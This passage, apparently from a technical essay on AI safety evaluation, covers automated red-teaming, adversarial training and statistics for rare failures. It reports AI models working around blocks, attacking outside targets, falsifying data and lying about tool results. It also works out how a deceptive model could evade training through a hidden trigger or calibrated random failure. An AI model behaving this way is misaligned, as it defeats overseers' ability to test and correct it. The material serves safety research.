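A simple approach is to add a *novelty reward* for prompts that differ from earlier ones. The difference is usually measured by word overlap or by distance between embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, object that two prompts can differ on such measures while aiming at the same harm in the same way. Yun and colleagues print examples that support this objection. The prompts come from an attacker with a novelty reward and are worded differently, but all belong to one category, non-violent crime.

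*Generative flow networks* (GFlowNets) replace the goal of a high average with the goal of sampling each prompt in proportion to its reward. If A has a reward of 0.9 and B has 0.6, the attacker should use A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, whereas an attacker that maximizes average reward would use only A. Training minimizes

(log q(x) + log Z − log R(x))²,

where R(x) is the reward and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. The expression is zero when q(x) = R(x)/Z. The version that Yun and colleagues use sets R(x) = q_ref(x) exp(h(x)/β), which makes the ideal attacker the same as before. Its advantage lies in the training, which can keep learning from old successes that the attacker no longer produces.

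GFlowNet attackers can still collapse. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to unreliable rewards and to errors in estimating Z, which nobody can calculate exactly. Classifiers often give meaningless text a harm score of 0.2 or 0.3, and there is so much meaningless text that sampling in proportion to reward can produce mostly nonsense. If a million nonsense prompts score 0.2 and a hundred real attacks score 1, an ideal sampler produces a real attack only 0.05% of the time. The paper's method compares prompts in pairs so that Z cancels out, ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, and gives no reward to prompts that contain very improbable words. Its attacker found 134 distinct attacks, compared with 17 for an ordinary GFlowNet, and 92% of its attempts succeeded.

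Quality-diversity search divides the possible attacks into cells and looks for a strong attack in each. Wang and colleagues use a grid with 14 categories of risk on one axis and styles of attack, such as role play, on the other. A new attack competes only with others in its cell, so even a weak attack is worth keeping if its cell is empty. The search aims for the maximum in each cell rather than one average. Wang and colleagues trained several specialized attackers this way and covered 27.63% more of the grid than earlier methods. But the grid contains only the risks and styles that its designers listed, so filling it does not rule out other kinds of failure.

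Yun and colleagues change the target instead. At regular intervals, they train it to refuse the prompts that have worked so far, then restart the attacker from scratch. In the two-attack example, once the target refuses A, only B earns a reward. The variety of attacks leveled off within five rounds, and training the target added about 6% to the running time. The attacker found prompts in 6 of the classifier's 11 hazard categories, while the examples from each of the other trained attackers fell into a single category.

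That figure depends on what the classifier counts as harmful. The printed example for specialized advice, one of the six categories, is a request for the usual treatment for tetanus, which most people would want a model to answer. A search for varied prompts will also find many kinds of false alarm, and a developer who trains on them teaches the model to refuse reasonable questions.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *PIPETTE* that attackers can earn diversity bonuses while keeping the same strategy, by changing capital letters, rephrasing sentences or adding irrelevant text. They studied *indirect prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in an email or web page redirect an AI agent from its user's task. Two leading attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, have such bonuses built in.

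To measure strategies instead of wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked. They reduced the descriptions to a small set of recurring strategies, then had a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how well that set explained attacks from a separate collection. This score should keep rising if an attacker keeps discovering new strategies. For RL-Hammer it levelled off near 0.20 with one target model and 0.35 with another, and for PISmith it stagnated or fell after the first two measurements. Their own method, PIPETTE, gives a bonus for a successful attack only to the extent that earlier strategies fail to explain it, and it reached about 0.60 and 0.77. PIPETTE has some advantage in this comparison because it trains with the same kind of rating, but that does not explain why the other two methods' scores stopped rising.

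### Does training on the attacks help?

Christiano proposed adversarial training as a way to enforce acceptable behaviour. As Hubinger explains the idea, an adversary searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and training penalizes the model for its behaviour on them. With a reward that counts unacceptable answers as very bad, the developer is trying to solve

max over policies π of min over prompts x of E_π[r(x, y)].

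In adversarial training, an attacker searches for prompts that produce the model's worst behaviour, and the developer trains the model on them. A type of prompt that makes up one in a million ordinary training episodes probably won't appear among 100,000 of them. If an attacker finds it and the developer adds 1,000 variants, it makes up about 1% of the training data, and ordinary training on the average can correct the model's behaviour. Adversarial training therefore still optimizes an average, but over a set of prompts that deliberately includes many that cause failures. It improves the true minimum only to the extent that the attacker can find the prompts that produce it.

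In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested the idea at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Christiano had suggested the project. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The researchers treated a continuation that injured a character as the stand-in for a catastrophe. They did not change the story-writing model, but trained a separate classifier to reject such continuations, and counted it as a failure when the classifier let one through.

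The researchers began with 166,210 labelled examples from fan fiction, most of them harmless. They then replaced some with examples from three kinds of attack. Contractors wrote 1,492 by hand, the language model GPT-3 produced 12,514 paraphrases, and contractors made another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. People labelled every example, because no program could reliably tell whether a sentence implied an injury.

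Contractors using the tool took 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. Doubling the search time helps against an attacker who gives up quickly. If search times follow an exponential distribution, someone who spends 26 minutes with the tool succeeds 86% of the time against the original classifier and 63% of the time against the final one. Someone who spends a working day is practically certain to succeed against either.

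Performance on ordinary continuations did not change. The original classifier and its three successors each missed two or three of the 2,447 continuations that contained injuries in a new set of 100,033. They missed so few because they rejected any continuation with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%. This strict threshold also discarded roughly a quarter of the harmless continuations, but raters liked the remaining text almost as much as unfiltered text. Filtering reduced injuries from 2.4% of continuations to about 0.002%, with or without adversarial training. The test was too small to show a moderate further improvement, because halving the miss rate would have meant one miss instead of two.

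The failures that contractors found in the final classifier were milder, with injuries more often implied than described, but the researchers found more blatant ones when they used the tool themselves. More encouragingly, attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so training had apparently removed old failures without creating many new ones. In his AXRP interview, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for much higher reliability, and he thought it had probably made little progress against attacks unlike those in training.

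Later experiments have used trained attackers in place of contractors. Yun and colleagues trained four small language models to refuse the prompts from each attack method, then tested them on prompts from six methods. The table gives the share of prompts that the models resisted, averaged over the four models:

| Trained on attacks from | Average over six methods | Most successful method |
|---|---|---|
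| No attacks | 39.6% | 3.5% |
| REINFORCE | 81.5% | 45.0% |
| Novelty reward | 82.9% | 51.5% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% | 71.9% |
| *Active Attacks* | 99.7% | 99.3% |

The average makes the other methods look better than they are, because two of the six attack methods were so weak that even models without the extra training resisted about 98% of their prompts. The differences are much larger in the last column, where the attacker uses the best of the six methods. For one target, 31.28% of the prompts from *Active Attacks* got past the GFlowNet-trained model, while only 0.07% of GFlowNet prompts got past the model trained on *Active Attacks*.

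Training on more varied attacks produced broader protection in this experiment, and the protection carried over when Yun and colleagues used the same prompts to train larger models. One of the trained models also did about as well as before on six general tests, though these do not measure how often it refuses harmless questions. The main limitation is that the test prompts came from searches that had ended before the final safety training, so the results do not show how the finished models would do against a new search aimed at them.

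He and colleagues tested trained models against new searches and found that training on a more successful attacker's attacks can leave a model more vulnerable than training on a weaker attacker's. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of 560 training tasks, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer, and collected 7,132 successful attacks to RL-Hammer's 4,282. They used reinforcement learning to train one model on each set of attacks, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on each model, two of which could revise an attack over about 250 attempts. The strongest of the three succeeded on 47.5% of tasks against the model trained on PISmith's attacks, and on 27.5% against the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

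Training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker model in three of four comparisons, but the evaluation used only 40 tasks. The main comparison was 19 tasks against 11, and the other three differed by only one or two tasks. The experiment is good evidence that a high attack success rate does not guarantee useful training data, but much weaker evidence that PISmith's data are generally worse. PIPETTE combined a wider range of attack strategies with a more detailed training method, and reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks to between 0% and 10% on the three models tested. Because PIPETTE changed both the attacks and the training, that result alone does not show how much the wider range of strategies contributed.

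Protection can also make a model less useful. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before adversarial training. After it learned to imitate good behaviour on RL-Hammer's attacks, the strongest attack succeeded only 15% of the time, but the model also completed only 15% of ordinary tasks. An agent that stops working whenever a document looks suspicious is hard to hijack, just as a model that refuses everything is hard to misuse. PIPETTE largely avoided this loss of usefulness.

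### What about the failures nobody finds?

The main objection to adversarial training is that fixing the failures a search has found gives little evidence about the others. Suppose a model has 100 flaws and a search finds 90. After the developer fixes those, the same search finds nothing, but it could also find nothing if 910 flaws remained instead of 10. A second search with a different method is more informative, as when *Active Attacks* succeeded against GFlowNet-trained models, but it cannot reveal flaws that both methods miss.

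The problem is most serious for a model that behaves well under testing and waits for an opportunity to do harm. Such a model could look for a sign that testing is over. Hubinger gives an example from Christiano of a sign that no tester can fake, the prime factors of RSA-2048. This 2,048-bit number is the product of two large primes and comes from a public factoring challenge. Nobody had published its factors when Hubinger wrote, but someone might one day. A model could check a proposed factorization with a single multiplication and behave badly only if it was correct. To trigger the bad behaviour in training, the adversary would have to factor the number first. The same trick works with any condition that is easier to check than to produce.

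Training on other failures would not help much in this case. The model already behaves well on every input the adversary can construct, so training never penalizes what it would do when given the factors.

One reply is that most flaws are broader than a deliberate trigger. A model that misunderstands something is likely to fail on many related inputs, so correcting some of those failures can correct the rest. Ziegler and colleagues found evidence of this when training on examples that contractors wrote by hand also made the classifier harder to fool with the tool. This supports using adversarial training against ordinary errors and against human attackers, who have to find a working prompt themselves, but it offers little reassurance about a deliberate trigger.

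Another reply is to deny the model any sign that training is over. Ziegler told AXRP that a deceptive model could then still fail at random, rarely enough that it would probably get through training but often enough that it would eventually act in deployment. The best failure rate for such a model follows from a short calculation. Suppose training has m steps, deployment has n, and any bad action in training leads developers to correct the model. If c is the probability of behaving well at each step, the model succeeds with probability

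c^m (1 − c^n),

which is highest when c^n = m/(m + n). The chance that the model then acts badly at least once in deployment, if it gets that far, is n/(m + n), almost the same as in Hubinger's earlier calculation for a model with an unknown failure rate. With ten million training steps and a million deployment steps, it is 9%. So hiding the difference between training and deployment makes long testing worthwhile, but the testing has to be much longer than the deployment to bring the risk close to zero. And a model that sees a real factorization of RSA-2048 knows the difference anyway.

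Hubinger's main reply is *relaxed adversarial training*, which develops an idea of Christiano's. The adversary only has to describe a bad input, for instance as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than produce one. Christiano calls such a description a *pseudo-input*. A checker then estimates how the model would behave on an input that fits the description, and training penalizes the model if that behavior would be unacceptable.

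In a similar case from the Redwood paper, quoted in the AXRP transcript, a model misbehaves whenever a hash of its input (a scrambled number calculated from the text) starts with 80 zero bits. That happens for about one input in 10²⁴, far too rarely for random testing to find. With 40 zero bits, it would happen for about one in a trillion, and a service that answers a billion queries a day would receive such an input roughly every three years. An adversary who could read the condition from the model's internal workings would not need to find an input that triggers it.

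Without some limit on descriptions, the adversary could say "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", and no model could pass, because the description assumes the failure it is supposed to reveal. Christiano would restrict which descriptions the adversary may use. Hubinger instead allows any description and sets the penalty by multiplying the probability that the described situation occurs in deployment by the probability that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. If a situation has a 2% chance of occurring and the model would misbehave in it 90% of the time, the penalty is 1.8%. The description about killing everyone gets a very small penalty if such inputs are very unlikely to occur.

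This penalty combines a maximum with an average, because the adversary searches for the description with the largest product, and each product is a probability over deployment. The penalty can underestimate the total risk. If a model has 50 unrelated triggers, each with a 0.1% chance of causing harm in deployment, the total risk is about 5%, but the penalty reflects only 0.1% unless the adversary finds a description that covers many triggers at once.

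Relaxed adversarial training moves the difficulty from finding inputs to understanding the model. The checker has to judge how the model would react to something nobody can show it, which requires reliable tools for interpreting the model's internal workings. Hubinger sees some hope because a condition that the model never tests for cannot affect its behaviour, so the checker can concentrate on the conditions it does test for.

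The checker also has to be trustworthy, and in Hubinger's proposal it is a more capable system built from the model itself. If the model is already deceptive, its checker may be too. Hubinger suggests using an earlier version that developers still trust. If that version finds a problem, the developers can search saved copies of the model for the point where the problem began and retrain from just before it. This works only if they check often enough that the model never becomes able to deceive its checker between inspections.

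## Which statistic do safety evaluations report?

After training a model against attacks, developers have to measure how often it still fails. The result depends on which prompts they use and how many attempts they allow. Developers publish these results in *system cards*, safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes three kinds of test. The first estimates average behaviour on ordinary traffic, the requests people really send. The second averages over hard cases, which the developer picks because models tend to fail on them. The third gives an attacker several attempts at the same goal and counts the goal as reached if any attempt works. The table has one example of each, for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

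| Test | Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54,218 ordinary coding tasks from inside OpenAI | A seriously misaligned action | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Office tasks in which the model has just met a warning or a block | Working around it | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks hidden in material that the model reads | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The rows measure different behaviours, so they aren't comparable. Astra does better than its predecessor in all of them, but its failure rate is below one in a thousand in one test and almost one in five in another. Only the coding figure helps to predict how many incidents will occur in normal use, and OpenAI warns that error rates on its hard prompts do not represent average traffic. Hard cases are useful for comparing models that rarely fail on ordinary requests. The figure for 15 attempts is the closest to what a persistent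 attacker would achieve.

### Replaying ordinary conversations

Before a release, there is no ordinary traffic to measure for the new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) instead replays conversations that users had with older models. The researchers pick a user's message at random, keep the conversation up to that point and have the new model write the next answer. Another model then checks the answer for each kind of misbehaviour. The forecast is the share of answers that contain misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

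The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results.

OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. It covers nine of the categories, so three model changes give 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). In the other 14, where the real rate changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

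Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism. All four models had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so the test predicted no change at any of the three releases. In real traffic, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6. Without these three cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts 7 out of 10, a much smaller gap. Most of the evidence is also retrospective, since only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, the one model whose forecasts Williams and colleagues fixed before they looked at the outcomes.

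Still, hard prompts are likely to be a poor guide to ordinary use. Suppose an older and a newer model each fail on 100 prompts out of a million, with no overlap. A test made of the older model's 100 failures would give it a failure rate of 100% and the newer model 0%, although users would see equally many failures from both. Something like this may have happened with non-violent crime, where GPT-5.4 failed on 0.0% of the hard prompts but in 11.4 of every 100,000 real answers. In the Astra card, OpenAI similarly explains older models' low scores on a fixed set of attacks by noting that attackers designed those prompts to defeat earlier models.

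A simulation is also harder for a model to recognize as a test than a conventional evaluation is. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own conversations into tests and real use. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of those from each conventional evaluation. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, neither the average nor the worst result from that test describes its behaviour in real use.

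### Where the simulation went wrong

The simplest possible forecast is that every rate will stay as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but not overall (p = 0.66). The overall score measures how improbable each forecast makes the observed counts, so large errors about common behaviours dominate it. Three categories largely decided the result, in cases per 100,000 answers:

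| Behaviour | Unchanged rate | Simulation | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation did well on lying about tools and poorly on fabricated facts, and these results almost cancelled out. Its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, which made the overall result unfavourable to the simulation.

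Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it matters most. It was more accurate than assuming an unchanged rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers do care most about large changes, but they can't know before the release which categories will have them. When the simulation predicts a large change, the change may be real or the prediction may be a large error.

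The evidence that the simulation predicts exact rates better than hard prompts do is also weaker than it looks. The simulation came closer in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result does not count as confirmation. The forecasts they had registered before the release gave p = 0.13.

The errors may be fixable, though. To find their source, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own real traffic, so any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment, for instance from tools that did not respond as they would in ChatGPT. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The median error was already smaller, at a factor of 1.5 (OpenAI,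 *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

Tools are a bigger problem for agents, which may call hundreds of them in one task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. When a judge compared real and simulated runs of Astra's coding work, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. But Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, so replaying real work does not fully hide the test from a newer model.

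Even a perfect simulation would give an average that depends partly on the users. In most categories, a single model's weekly rate often varied more than the rate changed from one model to the next. Changes in the model's standing instructions and in what people asked may each explain some of this variation. The forecasts also leave out business customers, programmers who use the models through their own software, and conversations with attached files.

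Outside researchers have no access to private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. In 64% of comparisons, they correctly predicted from the public data which of two models would misbehave less.

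OpenAI estimates that the method can detect misbehaviour only if it occurs at least once in about 200,000 messages. A model that gives a million answers a day could therefore misbehave in a particular way about five times a day without being detected. The limit is higher for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found none, but it could only rule out kinds that occur in more than about 0.003% of answers, or 29 times a day at the same volume. OpenAI therefore recommends using the simulation to supplement red-teaming, not replace it.

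### From one attempt to many

ASR@k has the same form as pass@k, with the attacker's success in place of the model's. Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a harmful request succeeds, allowing for both the attacker's choice of wording and the randomness of the model's answer. For independent attempts and a test with m requests,

ASR@k = (1/m) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k],

where p_i is the success probability for request i. This takes the worst case over attempts but a plain average over requests. A model with an ASR@1,000 of 1% on 100 requests may have given in on the most dangerous one.

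For any single request, the chance that all attempts fail decreases exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that all fail is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100. But when John Hughes and colleagues measured attack success over many requests in 2024, they found a much slower decline for most models. The share of requests on which all attempts had failed followed a power law, so every tenfold increase in attempts divided it by about the same factor.

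Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. Suppose the success probabilities of the requests are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of holding out is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1),

so the model holds out on a tenth of requests after 9 attempts and on a hundredth after 99. Requests with a high p drop out early. After k attempts, most of those that remain have a success probability of roughly 1/k or less, and the speed of the decline depends on how many such requests there are.

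More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the share falls as k^(−b) if the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). The converse also holds under mild conditions, so we can infer how the requests are distributed near zero from a power law in the results. The even spread corresponds to b = 1. With b = 0.5, more requests have success probabilities close to zero, and an attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to reduce the holdouts to a tenth.

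Llama 3 8B was the one model in the data that did not follow a power law. The attack succeeded on all 159 requests within the allowed number of attempts. The number of requests on which it had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law predicts, because there was no group of very resistant requests to slow the decline. If some requests have a success probability of exactly zero, ASR@k levels off below 100%, as it would at 1% for Model B from the first section.

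Real attackers also face limits that the formula leaves out. In the Astra card, OpenAI lists blocking requests and banning accounts among its defences against biological misuse. These measures can protect people without lowering p, because they reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets.

### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Measuring ASR@1,000 directly takes 1,000 attempts per request. Extrapolating from 100 would take less compute. The simplest method, using each request's observed success rate as p in the formula, gives p = 0 for any request with no successes in 100 attempts, which implies that no attempt will ever succeed. But a request with a true p of 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts and a 99.3% chance of at least one success in 1,000.

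Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER that avoids this. It assumes that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). The method finds the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. Under this distribution, the average chance of holding out for N attempts is

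Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, the ratio Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N) is close to N^(−α), so

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α).

This is the power law of Schaeffer and colleagues with b = α. Feng and colleagues usually start from the measured ASR@n for a small n, which removes the constant in front:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α.

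If 100 attempts all fail on half of the requests, the formula predicts that 1,000 attempts will all fail on 16% of them if α is 0.5, and on 35% if α is 0.16. A small α therefore means that risk grows slowly with more attempts. Feng and colleagues say the opposite in one passage, which is inconsistent with their formula.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two automated judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1,000, then predicted it from 100 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Their introduction gives an error of 1.25 points, but 1.66 is both the average of the 12 individual errors and the figure in their abstract.

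The predictions were too low in nine of the 12 cases, by as much as 6 points, so a developer who relied on them would slightly underestimate the risk. In three cases, a statistical test rejected the Beta distribution or gave a doubtful result, and Feng and colleagues suggest that too many requests had success probabilities near 0 or 1. The Beta distribution also assumes that every request has some chance of success, so the method always predicts that ASR@N will approach 100% as N grows, which would be badly wrong for a model like B.

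In some cases, the choice of judge mattered more than the method's error. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, ASR@1,000 was 98% under one judge and 88% under the other. Over 1,000 attempts, a judge that mislabels 0.1% of harmless answers as harmful would give a completely harmless model an ASR@1,000 of 63%.

Two of the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini changed places as the number of attempts grew. One uses a trained attacking model, and the other makes random changes to the text of the request. The fitted distributions, with α = 0.16 for the trained attacker and 0.37 for the random changes, give these success rates:

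| Attempts | Trained attacker | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 15 | 52% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 90% |

At 1,000 attempts per request, the trained attacker had succeeded on 75% of requests and the random changes on 93%. The trained attacker succeeds quickly on some requests and almost never on others, while the random changes have a modest chance on most of them. Halving the number of requests on which an attack has not yet succeeded takes about 6.5 times as many attempts with the random changes and 76 times as many with the trained attacker. A developer who tested with one attempt per request would wrongly conclude that the trained attacker was the greater threat.

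Feng and colleagues also suggest reporting the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate, instead of the success rate at a given number of attempts. This number is easier to compare with how many attempts a real attacker could make. With the random changes, succeeding on 95% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B took 484 attempts per request, and SABER predicted 466 from 200 attempts.

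### Any attempt or every attempt

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure whether a model can do something at all. A person who wants to misuse the model can usually try again, so one success in several attempts is enough to cause concern. In several of the hacking tests for Astra, OpenAI therefore counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. In one test, the model had to work out how software functions without its source code, using 262 compiled files made from 19 programs. Given four attempts at each file, Astra solved 99.2% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%.

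Another test divides attacks on 41 known software flaws into 16 steps and pools five attempts. A model gets credit for each step that any attempt reached, and full credit if any attempt completed the attack. A model can score well on a flaw by reaching different steps in different attempts, even if no single attempt reached all of them. Astra scored 100%, though OpenAI thinks the model's knowledge of old flaws may have inflated the result.

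One success is most useful to an attacker who can recognize it. An attacker can easily tell when a break-in has worked, but someone with four different laboratory protocols, only one of them right, may not be able to tell which to follow. For biology, OpenAI is pessimistic in a different way. It counts every refusal as a correct answer, because a model may refuse a question it could have answered. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%. The warning threshold was 80%, so whether the model crossed it depended on the choice of statistic.

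People who depend on a model need it to succeed in every attempt. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 9 of 10 long hacking exercises at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. OpenAI's account of the test does not give the number of attempts, so "at least once" is hard to interpret. If Astra never solves one exercise and solves the other nine equally often, its success rate on each of the nine is about 66%. With four attempts at every exercise, it would on average solve 89% of the exercises at least once, but only 17% all four times. An attacker would care about the higher figure, and a company that used the model to test its own defences without supervision would care about the lower one.

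Safety under attack also depends on every attempt. In OpenAI's test with attackers who adapt their approach during a conversation, the model passes with a budget of n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. Its pass rate over all requests is therefore 1 − ASR@n. The security company Gray Swan applied the same principle to a set of 1,810 attacks to estimate the figures of 27.0% and 8.5% at the start of this section.

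For other attacks of that type, OpenAI reports an average per attempt. Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts and its predecessor 96.23%. If every attack had the same chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 44% of the time against the predecessor and 3% of the time against Astra. Real attacks vary in their chance of success, so the true figures would be lower if each attack's chance stays the same from one attempt to the next.

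The unit of counting can hide failures in the same way. OpenAI tests how Astra handles mental health crises in long simulated conversations, and reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. If 99% of messages comply and violations are independent, 18% of conversations with 20 model messages contain at least one violation. The share of conversations with a violation probably matters more for a vulnerable user.

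Outside testers of Astra reported how often it misbehaved over many runs of one difficult situation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, simulated hard hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. At the second rate, 0.4%, an organization that ran 100 such exercises a day would have a 33% chance of at least one attack on any given day.

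Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified data in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo does not treat the low rate as strong evidence that Astra is safe, because the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days to examine it. The institute likewise could not tell how much Astra's attacks depended on its suspicion that the targets were simulated.

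## Can failures too rare to sample be estimated?

Apollo's 10,000 runs were enough to measure a failure that occurred 17 times, but they would have had a 99% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a million runs. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, or roughly exp(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Showing at that confidence that a model fails less than once in a million answers takes about three million trials if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one does.

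The test also has to be much larger than the deployment. A developer who wants at most a 1% chance of any failure in N answers needs to show that p is below 0.01/N, which takes about 300N trials without a failure. Each year of use would therefore require 300 years' worth of answers in testing. Several methods need fewer trials, but each depends on an assumption that developers can't check from the trials.

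### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that gets a harmless answer may still have come close to getting a harmful one. Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic make use of this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure the failure probability of each prompt in a sample, then work out how the highest value should grow with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that one prompt in n exceeds. This is roughly what to expect from the worst of n prompts. The law they fit is

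−log Q(n) = C n^(−c),

where C and c are positive constants. It comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values, which allows three general shapes for the far tail of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel shape, for the score −log(−log p). The logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score is then a straight line, and they fit that line to the ten riskiest prompts.

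Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁴. If Q is this threshold probability, the tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log₁₀ Q by 2/3, from 6 to 4. If that ratio holds, two more tenfold increases should bring it to 4 × (2/3)² ≈ 1.78. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore fail about 1.7% of the time, although no prompt in a sample of 1,000 would have looked dangerous.

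To test the method, the researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the 28% of forecasts outside the tenfold range must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error was still below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten.

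These forecasts mostly concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which researchers can compute exactly with a single run of the network but which excludes the same instructions worded differently. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the model would fail on the worst prompt more than half the time in 75% of cases.

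The forecasts also helped choose which of two models should write attack prompts, a cheap one that could write many or an expensive one that wrote better ones. Following the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

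The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample and that the riskiest prompts in the sample and in deployment belong to the same tail. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger that always causes a failure, a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing it. The fitted line then describes only the prompts without the trigger. The largest deployments in the experiments were about 1,000 times the size of the sample, so forecasts for billions of prompts remain untested.

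### Sampling from a less safe model

Forecasts of this kind require each prompt's failure probability, which is hard to measure when it is small. *Importance sampling* estimates it by drawing answers from a model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 10,000 draws, and a less safe version gives that answer once in five. In 500 draws, the original has a 95% chance of producing no failures, while the less safe version produces about 100. Each of those counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a failure, so the total is 0.05 failures in 500 draws, which gives the correct probability of 0.0001.

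In general, if p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of answer y under the original and the less safe model, and h(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k draws is

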